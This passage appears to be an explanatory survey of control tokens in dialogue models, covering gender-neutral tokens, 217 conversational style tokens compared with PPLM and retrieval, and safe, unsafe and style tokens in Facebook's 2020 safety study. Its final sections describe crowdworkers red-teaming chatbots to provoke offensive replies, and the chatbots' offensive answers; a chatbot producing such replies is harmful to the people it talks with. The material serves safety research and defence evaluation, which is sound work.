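Dinan and colleagues compared the token with two ways of changing the training data. One of these, counterfactual data augmentation, copies every conversation that contains a gendered word and swaps each gendered word for its partner on a list of pairs, so "grandmother" becomes "grandfather". The swaps can produce ungrammatical sentences, and they miss any word that isn't on the list.

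The other method was to collect new data. Annotators rewrote existing personas with the opposite gender and wrote new ones, for a total of 2,629. Even after seeing an adventurous woman as an example, the people writing new personas produced three times as many male characters as female ones, and the researchers discarded the male ones. Crowdworkers then used the balanced set for 507 new conversations, about 6% of the size of the original dataset, with instructions to assume that men and women in this world are equals.

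The table gives results for test conversations where the human reply had no gendered words and for those where it had only female ones. "Rate" is the percentage of the model's words that are gendered, and "male" is the percentage of those gendered words that are male. F1 covers the whole test set.

| Model | Rate (human: none) | Male (human: none) | Rate (human: female only) | Male (human: female only) | F1 |
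|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human replies | 0 | – | 4.03 | 0 | – |
| Baseline | 2.37 | 88.4 | 2.44 | 78.0 | 11.42 |
| Augmentation | 0.88 | 71.0 | 1.20 | 56.2 | 11.62 |
| New data | 2.76 | 82.4 | 4.59 | 72.1 | 10.44 |
| Token | 0.14 | 68.8 | 4.80 | 2.7 | 11.38 |
| All three | 0.14 | 64.2 | 5.84 | 7.1 | 11.99 |

The new data alone did little and lowered F1. Augmentation reduced the male share but also halved the rate of gendered words where the human had used female ones. The two models with the token came much closer to the human pattern.

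However, this test gave them a large advantage because, for every conversation, they received the token for the bin of the human reply. That information isn't available to a deployed chatbot. The 2.7% therefore shows that the model follows its token, but doesn't show that it can predict when a reply should mention a woman. Even with this advantage, the token alone did not improve F1 over the baseline.

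A fairer test uses one bin for every conversation, and Dinan and colleagues ran it on the model that combined all three methods:

| Bin used throughout | Rate | Male | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gendered words | 0.14–0.24 | 25–64 | 11.61 |
| Male only | 6.3–7.2 | 96–98 | 10.60 |
| Female only | 4.8–5.8 | 7–16 | 10.57 |
| Both | 8.8–9.6 | about half | 9.79 |

With the neutral token, about 2 words in a thousand were gendered, compared with 24 to 37 for the baseline across the four groups of test conversations. F1 was still slightly above the baseline's. The other tokens lowered F1 somewhat, presumably because they add gendered words to replies that don't need any. More male words appeared with the "female only" token than female words with the "male only" token, which may reflect the imbalance in LIGHT.

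A safety classifier flagged 10.4% of the combined model's replies as offensive, compared with 14.3% of the baseline's and 13.0% of the human replies. Judges also compared conversations with the two models, and this time the combined model used the neutral token throughout. They found its gender harder to guess and its conversation just as engaging. Dinan and colleagues had found that asking about how easily gender could be guessed was more effective than asking about sexism or bias directly. Neither comparison included a model with only the token, so it is unknown how much of the improvement came from the token.

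### Why a word list is easy to control

A word list gives every reply a definite label, so the factor $P(z \mid x, y)$ in the Bayes' rule formula is exactly 1 or 0. An ideal token therefore removes every reply outside its bin and scales up the probabilities of the rest. For the neutral bin, the scaling factor is only about 1.6 (1/0.607) when the context doesn't help predict the bin, so the token's main effect is to remove replies from the other bins.

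The network also has little to learn, because the words to avoid are the same in every conversation, as they are for question marks but not for relatedness. There are also enough examples, unlike for repetition. If the new conversations were 6% of the original dataset, LIGHT has roughly 110,000 utterances, so even the rarest bin should contain about 5,000.

### The neutral token on BlenderBot

Xu and colleagues fine-tuned BST 2.7B with the same four bins but without augmentation or new data, which makes their experiment a better test of the token itself. The table gives figures for the model's replies to Reddit threads. The researchers don't define their figures for male and female words, but these look like the percentage of replies that contain at least one such word.

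| Setting | Male words | Female words | Flagged as offensive | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BST 2.7B, no token | 10.4% | 2.7% | 10.0% | 8.8 |
| No gendered words | 4.4% | 1.5% | 5.3% | 9.7 |
| Male only | 36.8% | 2.0% | 8.6% | 9.9 |
| Female only | 2.7% | 39.7% | 9.8% | 9.9 |
| Both | 29.2% | 27.6% | 9.6% | 10.3 |

The neutral token more than halved the number of replies with male words. This result is not directly comparable with the near-total removal on LIGHT, which was measured per word rather than per reply. At two gendered words per thousand, about 4% of twenty-word replies would still contain one. The "female only" token put a female word into 39.7% of replies, or 68.4% on ConvAI2 conversations, whereas an ideal token would reach 100%.

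Perplexity on human crowdsourced chat rose from 8.8 to 9.7. Some increase is unavoidable because people use gendered words, and a model with the neutral token gives those words very low probabilities. Judges found the neutral model as engaging as plain BlenderBot, splitting 50 to 50 between the two.

The fall in flagged replies, from 10.0% to 5.3%, is harder to explain. Extra fine-tuning isn't the reason, because the same model with its other three tokens stayed between 8.6% and 9.8%. Avoiding gendered words doesn't seem to be enough either. When Xu and colleagues banned the words on a gender word list during beam search, with no retraining, the classifier still flagged 9.4% of replies. If that list resembled the one used to define the bins, the token must have changed something else too. Perhaps human replies without gendered words are generally milder, for instance because fewer of them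 are about other people, and the model learned the mildness along with the vocabulary. The specificity token had a similar side effect on question-asking.

The benefit disappeared on conversations in which people had tried to make a chatbot say something offensive. Judges accepted 55.6% of the neutral model's replies and 55.0% of plain BlenderBot's, a difference of one reply across the test's 180 conversations. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that this may be the wrong test for a method aimed at gender bias. They still recommend the method because it leaves engagingness unchanged, but add that a full evaluation would need other measures.

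### Fewer gendered words and less bias

Dinan and colleagues illustrate bias in LIGHT with conversations that include one between a merchant and a wife. She remarks on the dust and says the room will take a while to clean, and he tells her they should both do their jobs. None of these lines contains a gendered word, so all of them would go into the neutral bin, and a model trained with the token would learn them as examples of gender-neutral speech.

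The neutral token also does not correct the under-representation of women. On Reddit threads, it cut the share of replies with female words from an already low 2.7% to 1.5%. A chatbot that never mentions women may be less likely to insult them, but it is no fairer to them than one that talks only about men.

Dinan and colleagues acknowledge that their lists are incomplete; "hag" and "wench", both common in LIGHT, are missing. They would prefer a continuous measure of gender and suggest that a classifier for sexism or bias could assign the labels instead. Xu and colleagues note that a fixed list also covers only words that are explicitly male or female.

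The following year, several of the same researchers took up the classifier idea in *Multi-Dimensional Gender Bias Classification* (Dinan, Fan et al., 2020), which distinguishes the gender of the person a text is about, the person it speaks to, and the person speaking. A single word list can't separate the three, but a developer might need to, for example to give a chatbot a feminine persona while having it talk to and about everyone in the same way.

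They also showed that a word list misses much of the gender information in text. They trained classifiers to label Wikipedia text as being about a man, a woman or neither, and the accuracy averaged over the three labels was 81.8%. After they removed all listed gendered words and all names, accuracy was still 73.3%, far above the 33% expected from guessing.

They then used a classifier to label 250,000 Reddit comments and trained a separate chatbot with tokens for each dimension, plus one with tokens from a word list. Each chatbot wrote 1,000 replies per token:

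| Token | Gendered words | Male share |
|---|---|---|
| About a woman | 1,151 | 19.7% |
| To a woman | 246 | 48.0% |
| As a woman | 227 | 51.0% |
| Word list, female | 1,158 | 18.2% |
| About a man | 800 | 91.6% |
| To a man | 372 | 75.0% |
| As a man | 402 | 71.6% |
| Word list, male | 1,459 | 94.8% |

The word list gave the strongest control over the words on it, as expected. The tokens for speaking as a woman or a man changed other features of the responses. With the feminine token, the model wrote "Awwww, that sounds wonderful", which no word list would mark as gendered. With the masculine token, it wrote "You can do it bro!"

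These tokens may not measure gender well. On ConvAI2, the classifier identified the speaker's gender with 54.8% accuracy and the listener's with 53.6%, compared with 50% for always giving the same answer. The labels for these two dimensions were therefore very noisy on ordinary chat. The patterns the tokens did capture look a lot like stereotypes, which are useful for detecting bias but not clearly something a chatbot should be asked to produce.

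A bias token can also improve one measure of bias while making another worse. In *Hi, my name is Martha*, Smith and Williams (2021) had two copies of BlenderBot talk to each other after one introduced itself with a typical man's or woman's name. They measured how far above 50% a classifier's accuracy was when it guessed the name's gender from the rest of the conversation, and how much the model's word use differed after men's and women's names. They then fine-tuned BlenderBot on such conversations. For the token, they marked each line "bias" or "no_bias" according to how typical its words were of that gender's conversations, and used "no_bias" at test time.

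| Model | Classifier's edge (points) | Difference in word use |
|---|---|---|
| Original BlenderBot | 1.40 | 0.098 |
| Fine-tuned, no token | 1.10 | 0.103 |
| Fine-tuned with the token | 0.12 | 0.150 |
| Fine-tuned with scrambled names | 0.15 | 0.035 |

The token nearly eliminated the bias as measured by the classifier, but increased it by about half as measured by word use. Replacing the names in the training conversations with random ones reduced the bias on both measures. Smith and Williams suggest that random names break the link between name and topic directly, while the token requires the model to work out which features of a line led to its label. Crowdworkers preferred the chatbot with the token to the original in 53% to 56% of comparisons.

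*I'm sorry to hear that* (2022) extends the approach to about 600 descriptions of people, covering traits such as disability, nationality and religion. A low-bias token reduced the variation in tone between descriptions by 24% in BlenderBot 2.0 and by 13% in DialoGPT. Excessive sympathy and confusion fell by more than half in BlenderBot 2.0, but its replies expressed more envy and hate, repeated the user's words more often and became slightly more offensive.

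## Tokens for 217 conversational styles

A word list can't separate a sympathetic reply from a pompous one, so training a model with style tokens requires a classifier to label the data. Smith and colleagues built chatbots the size of BlenderBot with tokens for 217 styles, including "calm", "scholarly", "money-minded" and "zany". They compared the tokens with two other methods of controlling style, then had crowdworkers chat with the models and guess the style.

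### Styles from conversations about photographs

For *Image-Chat*, Shuster, Humeau and colleagues (2018) collected about 202,000 conversations, each about a different photograph. They gave each of two crowdworkers a randomly chosen style, and the pair wrote up to three messages in total. In one example, a "fearful" speaker has heard something in the woods, and a "miserable" one answers that it was probably a wolf.

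Nearly all of the 217 styles come from a list of 638 personality traits. *Engaging Image Captioning Via Personality* (2018) kept 215 of these traits and dropped those that are hard to apply to a photograph, such as "allocentric" and "invisible". The other two styles are stray labels that occur in only a handful of Image-Chat messages.

The styles were assigned at random, regardless of the photograph or what the other person is like, so a style label gives a model information it couldn't easily infer. Shuster and colleagues had a model pick the human reply out of 100 candidates, and it succeeded 50.3% of the time with the style and 36.5% without it. Annotators who checked a sample of the messages judged that 83.1% clearly fit the assigned style.

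### Labelling ordinary chat with a classifier

Smith and colleagues first tried to train style tokens by fine-tuning a chatbot on Image-Chat, with each message's style attached. They mixed in BlenderBot's four text-only datasets, without style labels, so that the chatbot would also learn ordinary conversation. It still talked about pictures it hadn't been shown, and its style control carried over poorly to conversations outside Image-Chat. A style classifier recognised the requested style in 16.7% of the chatbot's replies to Image-Chat conversations, but in only 5.7% of its replies to Blended Skill Talk.

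They then used Image-Chat only to train the classifier, which was the 2.7-billion-parameter model pre-trained on Reddit, with an extra layer that scores each of the 217 styles. They trained it on the second and third messages of each conversation, because the first depends most on the photograph. The classifier takes each message and the one before it as input, since a remark may be sarcastic only as a reply to the previous message.

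The classifier then assigned a style to every message in the four text-only datasets. The researchers fine-tuned a fresh copy of the Reddit model on these datasets alone, leaving out the conversations about photographs. For each reply, they added its style to the end of the conversation so far.

The labels look sensible overall. The classifier labeled 17.5% of the messages in Wizard of Wikipedia "knowledgeable" and another 10.1% "scholarly". The most common style was "sympathetic" among the listeners in Empathetic Dialogues and "curious" in ConvAI2, where strangers get to know each other.

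### Leaving out a quarter of the labels

Smith and colleagues trained three versions of the chatbot. In the first, every training example included its style label. In the second, each example had a 75% chance of including its label. The third, which served as the baseline, had no labels in its training examples.

Leaving out some labels helps because a developer may also want the chatbot to talk normally, with no style. The 100% model always sees a style token during fine-tuning, so an input without one is unfamiliar at test time. In the notation used earlier, it learns $P(y \mid x, z)$ but has only what it retains from Reddit for $P(y \mid x)$. The 75% model learns both, because a quarter of its examples contain the conversation without a style token.

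The table shows results for replies to Blended Skill Talk conversations. Accuracy is the share of replies that the classifier assigned to the target style, and guessing would give 0.5%. The last column shows how predictable the replies were to a separate 90-million-parameter chatbot when all styles were equally common. Lower numbers mean more predictable replies.

| Training examples with a label | Token at test time | Accuracy, all styles equally common | Accuracy, styles as common as in training | Perplexity of the replies |
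|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Yes | 14.0% | 27.8% | 4.33 |
| 100% | No | 0.4% | 1.3% | 4.03 |
| 75% | Yes | 11.7% | 23.2% | 4.23 |
| 75% | No | 0.5% | 1.3% | 3.76 |
| 0% | No | 0.5% | 1.4% | 3.63 |

Without a token, the 100% model's replies had a perplexity of 4.03, compared with 3.63 for the baseline. The 75% model's replies had a perplexity of 3.76, which closed about two thirds of that gap, but its accuracy was 2.3 points lower when it did use a token. Perplexity on human replies is a better test of quality, because a model's dull replies are also very predictable. On that test, without a token, the 100% model scored 10.29, the 75% model 10.15 and the baseline 9.93, so leaving out labels closed only about 40% of the gap.

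Accuracy also varied a lot between styles. The more often a style occurred in the training data, the more reliably the 75% model produced it (correlation 0.66). About half of the training labels were positive styles, and with all styles equally common, the model hit 14.7% of the positive targets and 9.2% of the negative ones. Smith and colleagues kept the natural mix of styles and suggest that repeating examples of the rare ones would help.

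A separate measurement shows how much the model learned from its labels. When the 75% model received the classifier's label for each human reply in Blended Skill Talk, its perplexity on those replies fell from 10.15 to 9.44. Over a reply of 20 tokens, which is about the average there, this multiplies the probability of the human reply by

$$\left(\frac{10.15}{9.44}\right)^{20} \approx 4.3.$$

An ideal model would gain much more. By Bayes' rule, a label that fits the reply multiplies the reply's probability by $1/P(z \mid x)$. The most common style makes up 5.2% of the Blended Skill Talk training data, so even that label would multiply the probability by 19 if the conversation didn't help predict the next style. It helps only slightly, since a classifier given just the previous message predicted the next style correctly 2.1% of the time. The network therefore seems to have learned to use only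 part of the information in the labels.

Wrong style labels make the model perform worse. When styles were guessed from the previous message, the 75% model's perplexity rose to 11.14, higher than with no token. A developer who wanted the chatbot to choose a fitting style for each turn would need a better way to predict it.

### Retrieving a reply and changing its style

One rival method builds on *Retrieve and Refine* (2018), which tried to fix the short, generic replies of early chatbots. A retrieval model finds a human-written reply in the training set, and a generator writes the final reply with the retrieved one as extra input. Roller and colleagues tested a version in BlenderBot, where the generator had to learn when to copy from the retrieved reply and when to ignore it.

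Smith and colleagues trained a generator to produce the actual human reply from an input containing the conversation, a reply retrieved by a model with 660 million parameters, and the target style, in that order. They hoped that retrieval would find something relevant to say, leaving more of the generator's capacity for the style. In training, the retrieved reply is often a poor match for the human one, which discourages the generator from copying it.

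The generator sometimes copied the retrieved reply anyway. In a sample conversation, a user asks about the chatbot's weekend, and the retrieval model returns a reply that calls it "pretty okay". With the style "rustic (rural)", the generator repeats that reply word for word and adds "I live in the country" in brackets.

The researchers compared this system with an otherwise similar chatbot that had a style token but no retrieval. Both learned their styles directly from Image-Chat, as in the first attempt. Retrieval lowered accuracy from 5.7% to 3.3% on Blended Skill Talk and from 16.7% to 15.8% on Image-Chat. The researchers didn't check whether retrieval improved the replies in other ways, but they doubted it, because by then BlenderBot's largest models did better without retrieval. The method could still be useful to someone who already has a model for rewriting text in different styles,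 since it could restyle retrieved replies without training the chatbot further.

### Adjusting the activations while writing

*Plug and Play Language Models* introduced the other competing method, PPLM. While the chatbot generates a reply, PPLM leaves its weights unchanged but alters its activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes text. The original experiments used GPT-2, but Smith and colleagues applied PPLM to their own baseline chatbot to make the comparison fair.

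To choose each word, the program averages the chatbot's internal vectors for the reply so far and passes the average to a small style classifier. It then works backwards through the classifier and the chatbot to find small changes to the stored activations that would make the target style more likely. It applies those changes and repeats the process several times before picking the word.

Pushing towards the style alone could wreck the sentence, so the method also tries to keep the text plausible. *Plug-and-Play Conversational Models* (2020), another application of PPLM to dialogue, describes the direction of the change as the sum of two gradients. With $H$ for the stored activations and $y$ for the reply so far, this is

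$$\nabla_H \log P(z \mid x, y) + \nabla_H \log P(y \mid x).$$

The left-hand term favours text that the classifier assigns to the style $z$, and the right-hand term favours text that is likely under the unmodified chatbot. Together they increase the product $P(y \mid x)\,P(z \mid x, y)$. By Bayes' rule, an ideal control token would make the probability of each response proportional to this product. The token model learns the effect of a style once, in training, while PPLM recomputes it for every word.

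In return, PPLM needs very little training. Its style classifier is a single layer with 2,560 inputs and 217 outputs, or about 556,000 weights, compared with 2.7 billion in the chatbot. A developer can strengthen a style by taking larger steps, though steps that are too large make the text incoherent, and can also steer away from a style. Control tokens don't directly allow either. Smith and colleagues suggest that a number after the style could express its strength, but they didn't test this.

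They first checked their version of PPLM on an easier task, writing very positive or very negative film reviews. PPLM produced the intended sentiment 76.7% of the time and a model with a control token did so 82.2% of the time, a difference of five texts out of 90. Training the PPLM classifier took 0.4 hours, compared with 10.5 hours for the token model.

With 217 styles, PPLM did barely better than guessing. In the table, "ranking" means generating ten candidates, discarding repetitive ones and keeping the one that the small classifier scores highest.

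| Method | Style accuracy | Seconds per reply |
|---|---|---|
| Control token (75% model) | 7.1% | 1.7 |
| PPLM, no adjustment or ranking | 0.5% | 36.0 |
| PPLM, ranking only | 1.0% | 39.0 |
| PPLM, adjustment only | 0.7% | 46.6 |
| PPLM, both | 1.7% | 45.6 |

Adjusting the activations, the distinctive part of the method, raised accuracy by only about 0.2 points on its own. This is probably because a single layer on top of a fixed chatbot can separate good reviews from bad ones but not 217 styles from one another, so it gives little useful guidance for the adjustment. The method's training advantage also shrank. The classifier for 217 styles took 13.5 hours to train, longer than the 9.6 hours for the 75% model, though it used much less memory.

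The 45.6 seconds may understate the time needed. Ranking requires ten candidates, but the times with and without ranking are nearly the same, so both appear to be for one candidate. Generating even one takes far too long for live chat.

Both methods had to begin with the first three words of the human reply, which had its own style. This is probably one reason the token model scored 7.1% here, compared with 11.7% when it wrote the whole reply.

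### What the styles look like

Smith and colleagues print the 75% model's replies to about fifty randomly chosen conversations, leaving out five with potentially offensive content. Some styles are easy to recognize. When a user claims to have seen a red-haired mermaid in Mexico, the "knowledgeable" reply is, "Red hair is a recessive allele on chromosome 16. It is very rare." When a user hopes to become a surgeon, the "businesslike" reply is, "I hope to one day be a CEO of my own company."

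Other styles barely change the reply. A user asks whether the chatbot knows anyone who has "had it done" and could recommend someone. With the style "absentminded", it replies, "I don't know anyone personally, but I'm sure you could find someone on Yelp." With "humble", it gives the same answer, and with "youthful" or "earnest", the only difference is an exclamation mark. Beam search makes such similar replies more likely, because the style token changes the output only if it moves another reply to the top.

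The tokens also change what the chatbot says about itself. After a user mentions Florida State, the "cheerful" and "casual" chatbots say they graduated from there too, while the "adventurous" and "energetic" ones say they went to the University of Texas. Smith and colleagues describe style as a mixture of persona traits, moods, tones and word choice. A developer who switched tokens mid-conversation would therefore risk making the chatbot contradict what it had said about itself.

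### The same classifier as labeller and judge

All the accuracies for the 217 styles come from a classifier that is often wrong. It identified the assigned style for only 13.0% of human-written Image-Chat replies. That is about 28 times better than guessing, and some of the errors are probably minor, because the list treats "knowledgeable", "scholarly" and "intelligent" as different styles. Annotators found that 83.1% of messages fit their style, but they had a much easier task, since they didn't have to pick the style from 217.

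The true share of replies in the right style could therefore be higher than the 11.7% score, if the classifier often assigned a near-synonym, or lower, if the chatbot had learned to reproduce the classifier's mistakes.

The chatbot had ample opportunity to do so, because the same classifier almost certainly labelled its training data and evaluated its replies. The paper never states this outright, but its appendix describes only one style classifier, and the main text mentions no other for either task. The released models support this reading. ParlAI's *Model Zoo*, the model catalogue for Facebook's dialogue software, lists two style classifiers from the project. One uses both the message and the one before it, as the evaluation classifier did, and reproduces 99.73% of the style labels on held-out Blended Skill Talk conversations. The other uses only the message and reproduces 43.1% of them.

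The two types of classifier are almost equally accurate on Image-Chat (13.0% and 12.6%), yet they assign different styles to more than half of all replies. If an independent classifier accepted only 43.1% of the replies that the original one counted as correct, the 75% model's score would fall from 11.7% to about 5%, plus any correct replies the original had missed. This is a rough estimate, but even 5% would be ten times the rate from guessing.

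The chatbots scored higher than people, which suggests that the scores measure something other than human style. With all styles equally common, 17.2% of the 75% model's replies to Image-Chat conversations matched their target style, compared with 13.0% of human replies. Using the same classifier to label training data and score replies can't explain the whole gap, because the chatbot from the first attempt scored 16.7% after learning its styles from Image-Chat itself, without any of the classifier's labels. A model that picks the most typical reply for a style probably produces clearer examples of it than people, who vary more.

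The shared classifier also makes the comparison with PPLM less fair. The token model learned from labels assigned by the same classifier that judged its output, while a different and weaker classifier steered PPLM, so the gap between 7.1% and 1.7% may exaggerate the token's advantage. The two methods were much closer in the film-review test, where an outside classifier judged both. The comparison with retrieval doesn't have this problem, because both of those chatbots learned from the styles that crowdworkers had received.

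### What crowdworkers noticed

For a more independent evaluation, Smith and colleagues collected about 110 to 130 crowdworker conversations with each model. The crowdworkers then chose, from five options, the style they thought the model was meant to convey. Models without a token had never received the style counted as correct, so crowdworkers could only guess it. They also rated each model from 1 to 5.

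| Training examples with a label | Token at test time | Style identified | Empathy | Relevance | Humanness | Engagingness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Yes | 41.3% | 3.93 | 4.03 | 3.86 | 3.87 |
| 75% | Yes | 34.9% | 4.00 | 4.23 | 3.77 | 4.00 |
| 75% | No | 18.2% | 4.12 | 4.20 | 4.10 | 4.08 |
| 0% | No | 14.2% | 4.09 | 4.12 | 4.06 | 4.04 |

The tokens clearly had a noticeable but modest effect, and the differences in identification rates between models with and without a token are statistically significant. Random guesses among five options would be correct 20% of the time. If crowdworkers guessed whenever they didn't recognise the style, they recognised it in about 27% of conversations with the 100% model and 19% of those with the 75% model.

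The test also used favourable styles. The researchers chose ten that were very common in the training data and not synonymous, such as "sympathetic", "businesslike" and "youthful", and never offered "knowledgeable" and "complex" together. The model reproduces common styles best, so people would probably have recognised fewer of the other 207. A caption in the paper calls five of the ten negative, but the appendix lists only positive and neutral ones. The ratings therefore don't cover hostile or gloomy chatbots, although Xu and colleagues tested how calm and hostile styles affect offensiveness.

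The 75% model seemed less human with a style token, and its humanness score fell significantly, from 4.10 without a token to 3.77 with one. The 100% model scored 3.86, which is not significantly different from the other models' scores. The fixed style may be part of the reason, since few people are businesslike in every sentence of a friendly chat.

Smith and colleagues conclude that style control barely lowers ratings on the other measures, where none of the differences is significant. But the average ratings have standard errors of 0.07 to 0.11, so two models would have to differ by roughly 0.2 to 0.3 points for the difference to be significant. Both models that used a style token were rated slightly less engaging with it than without it, and the study was too small to show whether this was a real loss or chance.

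The ratings also support leaving out some of the labels. Without a token, the 75% model scored the same as or slightly higher than the baseline on all four measures, but the differences were too small to be meaningful. Crowdworkers didn't chat with the 100% model without its token, so the only evidence that it would have done worse comes from the perplexities.

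## Safe and unsafe tokens in Facebook's 2020 chatbot study

A chatbot that stays calm should insult people less often than one that imitates all of Reddit, so style tokens might also make chatbots safer. Xu and colleagues tested this in a broad comparison of ways to prevent offensive replies. They also trained a more direct control, a token that marks each reply as safe or unsafe.

### Safety labels on Reddit comments

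A safety classifier supplied the Safe and Unsafe labels. For the style tokens, the researchers borrowed the labelling method of Smith and colleagues.

Training this many models at BlenderBot's full size would have taken too much compute, so Xu and colleagues trained 400-million-parameter models from scratch on Reddit. These models therefore learned their control tokens during pre-training, as CTRL did, from far more examples than fine-tuning would have provided.

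The models then replied to Reddit threads they hadn't trained on (2,000 in the study's standard test). Two programs checked the replies. One searched for words on a list of offensive terms, and the other was a safety classifier Facebook researchers had built a year earlier.

| Token | Type | Contains a listed word | Flagged by the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 4.2% | 16.1% |
| Safe | safety | 0.9% | 6.1% |
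| Unsafe | safety | 22.8% | 74.4% |
| Calm | positive style | 2.0% | 3.8% |
| Cheerful | positive style | 1.6% | 4.9% |
| Relaxed | positive style | 9.3% | 13.0% |
| Casual | neutral style | 1.7% | 4.3% |
| Neutral | neutral style | 0.6% | 6.0% |
| Formal | neutral style | 2.2% | 6.7% |
| Angry | negative style | 55.8% | 65.7% |
| Hostile | negative style | 39.1% | 81.4% |
| Cruel | negative style | 37.2% | 85.9% |

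The classifier flagged 16.5% of human replies to Reddit threads as offensive, and the model, which had learned from such replies, had a similar rate without a token. The Safe token reduced the model's rate to 6.1%, and the Unsafe token raised it to 74.4%, so the model had clearly learned to associate each token with the matching kind of reply.

The classifier flagged even fewer replies with "calm" (3.8%) than with "Safe" (6.1%). With 2,000 replies each, the gap is more than three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be chance. One possible reason is that "Safe" is a broad category. If the labeller flagged about 16% of Reddit comments, the other 84% got the Safe label, including plenty of barely acceptable sarcasm and bickering. Calm comments are rarer and probably further from the borderline. The word list gives the opposite ranking, with 0.9% for "Safe" and 2.0% for "calm".

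A style's name can also be misleading. "Relaxed" counts as a positive style, but it more than doubled the share of replies with a listed word, perhaps because people swear more when they are relaxed.

Xu and colleagues don't name the classifier that labelled the training data. If it resembled the one that scored the replies, the Safe token's scores are too favourable, for the same reason as Smith and colleagues' style accuracies. Xu and colleagues make a similar point about chatbots that screen their replies with a classifier, and insist on human judges for those. This is less of a concern for the style tokens' safety scores because a style classifier supplied those tokens' labels.

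### The Safe token on BlenderBot

Xu and colleagues also fine-tuned the full-size BST 2.7B with the safety labels, but the token had much less effect on this model. The classifier flagged 8.0% of its replies to Reddit threads, compared with 10.0% for plain BlenderBot. On ConvAI2 conversations the rate fell from 1.8% to 0.5%, or from about 36 to 10 replies in 2,000. F1 on ConvAI2 was 0.185 with the token and 0.182 without it, so the token didn't make the replies less like human ones.

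A list of banned words worked just as well on Reddit threads. When the researchers blocked plain BlenderBot from using any word on a Carnegie Mellon University list, without retraining it, the classifier flagged 7.9% of its replies. Even the token for avoiding gendered words did better, with 5.3% flagged.

The fine-tuning data may explain the weak result. The paper doesn't specify the data for this model, but BlenderBot's usual fine-tuning sets are crowdsourced chats whose writers were told not to use toxic language. The classifier flags only 3.9% of human replies in ConvAI2. The few unsafe replies in such data probably look nothing like a Reddit argument. A model trained on them can learn to avoid the occasional rude remark in friendly chat, which fits the larger proportional drop on ConvAI2, but it may not learn what "Safe" should mean in other settings.

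### Conversations meant to provoke the chatbot

Some people try to make chatbots say offensive things. Earlier research cited by Xu and colleagues suggests that one in ten conversations with a bot may contain unprovoked abuse from the human. To study this, they collected the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue data, in which crowdworkers chatted with a bot for 14 turns and tried to provoke an offensive reply.

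After each reply, the crowdworker estimated how much of the population would find it unsafe: almost nobody, under 10%, under 50%, or more. Three other people then checked the labels. The collection has 5,784 conversations and 78,874 messages. About 40% of the messages are offensive, and the bots wrote a third of those.

Crowdworkers often began with profanity, which existing classifiers caught easily. New instructions suggested open questions about sensitive subjects instead. The bots then gave more unsafe replies, even though the crowdworkers wrote fewer offensive messages. Crowdworkers also got better at drawing out unsafe replies with practice, both across conversations and within a single one as they found the bot's weaknesses. Overall, the bots replied offensively to about a third of offensive messages and 12.9% of inoffensive ones.

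The adversarial safety test uses 180 of these conversations that the researchers kept out of the training data. Each chatbot writes the next reply in the same 180 partial conversations. Three judges rate every reply, and Xu and colleagues count only that last reply.

| Model | OK | Unsafe to most people |
|---|---|---|
| 400M, no token | 62.2% | 12.8% |
| 400M, "calm" | 60.0% | 16.1% |
| 400M, "hostile" | 21.1% | 40.6% |
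| BlenderBot (2.7B) | 55.0% | 12.2% |

The "hostile" token made the chatbot far worse, but "calm" didn't make it any better. The standard error of an OK rate $p$ measured on 180 replies is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{180}},$$

which is about 3.7 percentage points for rates between 55% and 60%. The difference between "calm" and no token is 2.2 points, or four replies, so it could easily be chance.

A test this small could fail to detect an improvement of a few percentage points. It would have detected a reduction as large as the one on ordinary Reddit threads, where "calm" eliminated about three quarters of the flagged replies. The same proportional reduction here would have cut the share of unacceptable replies from 37.8% to about 9%. The most likely explanation is that a chatbot can calmly go along with an offensive remark.

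The smaller models' apparent lead over BlenderBot should also be treated with caution. All six chatbots that supplied the test conversations were versions of BST 2.7B, so the crowdworkers had found questions that made that particular model fail. A different model may do slightly better simply because the questions weren't tailored to it.

This test doesn't include the Safe token at either size. Xu and colleagues chose "calm" and "hostile" for human evaluation because the style results looked promising. They also left the Safe token out of their engagingness comparisons, so all the evidence about the one token designed for safety comes from automatic measures.

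The Facebook researchers describe the control results as inconclusive compared with the other methods, but still worth further study. The conference version, *Bot-Adversarial Dialogue for Safe Conversational Agents* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2021), leaves out the description of the control method and most of the results, including those for the 400M models and the human judgements of "calm" and "hostile". One line in an appendix still gives the automatic scores for BlenderBot with the Safe token.

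Another appendix table lists the two style models, without explanation, among the chatbots used to collect conversations. Judges found 34.0% of the calm model's 206 messages offensive, compared with 89.5% of the hostile model's 181 and 29.4% of plain BlenderBot's 5,841. The researchers warn against using these figures to rank chatbots, because the crowdworkers' skill varied during the collection.

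### Checking replies and changing the training data

The methods that did well in the adversarial test all let the chatbot avoid continuing the current conversation. In a two-stage model, a safety classifier checks both the user's message and the chatbot's reply. If it flags either, the program discards the reply and changes the subject by proposing one of 1,087 harmless topics, such as paddleboarding.

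Baked-in safety teaches the chatbot to respond safely without a classifier running during conversations. Before training, a safety classifier checks each example. If it flags the last message or the human reply, the researchers replace the reply with a change of subject. The chatbot then trains as usual. This makes the chatbot easier to share and prevents someone who downloads it from simply removing the safety layer.

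The table compares these methods, all using BST 2.7B. The middle column gives the share of side-by-side comparisons in which judges preferred the method to plain BlenderBot, and the last column shows how often the method changed the subject in normal chats with people.

| Method | OK in adversarial test | Preferred to BlenderBot | Subject changes in normal chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain BlenderBot | 55.0% | – | – |
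| Baked-in, trained from scratch | 68.3% | 45% | 0.0% |
| Baked-in, fine-tuned | 75.6% | 46% | 0.0% |
| Baked-in, fine-tuned, second classifier | 78.3% | 49% | 0.5% |
| Two-stage, standard classifier | 87.2% | 45% | 2.6% |
| Two-stage, second classifier | 83.9% | 51% | 0.3% |
| Two-stage, topic filter only | 73.3% | 37% | 8.0% |
| Two-stage, adversarially trained classifier | 94.4% | 47% | 0.3% |
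| The same with a topic filter | 96.6% | 51% | 4.8% |

The "second classifier" was also trained on Reddit comments and chat messages that an earlier classifier had labelled. The topic filter flags politics, religion, drugs, medical advice, and sex or relationships, whether or not the text is offensive. Used alone, it was the only method in the table that made conversations significantly less engaging.

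The best safety classifier was trained on the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue data. It left 10 unacceptable replies out of 180, compared with 81 for plain BlenderBot, and rarely interrupted normal conversations. Part of its lead comes from training on the same kind of conversation used in the test, which is also the kind in which a deployed chatbot most needs protection. Xu and colleagues recommend this method.

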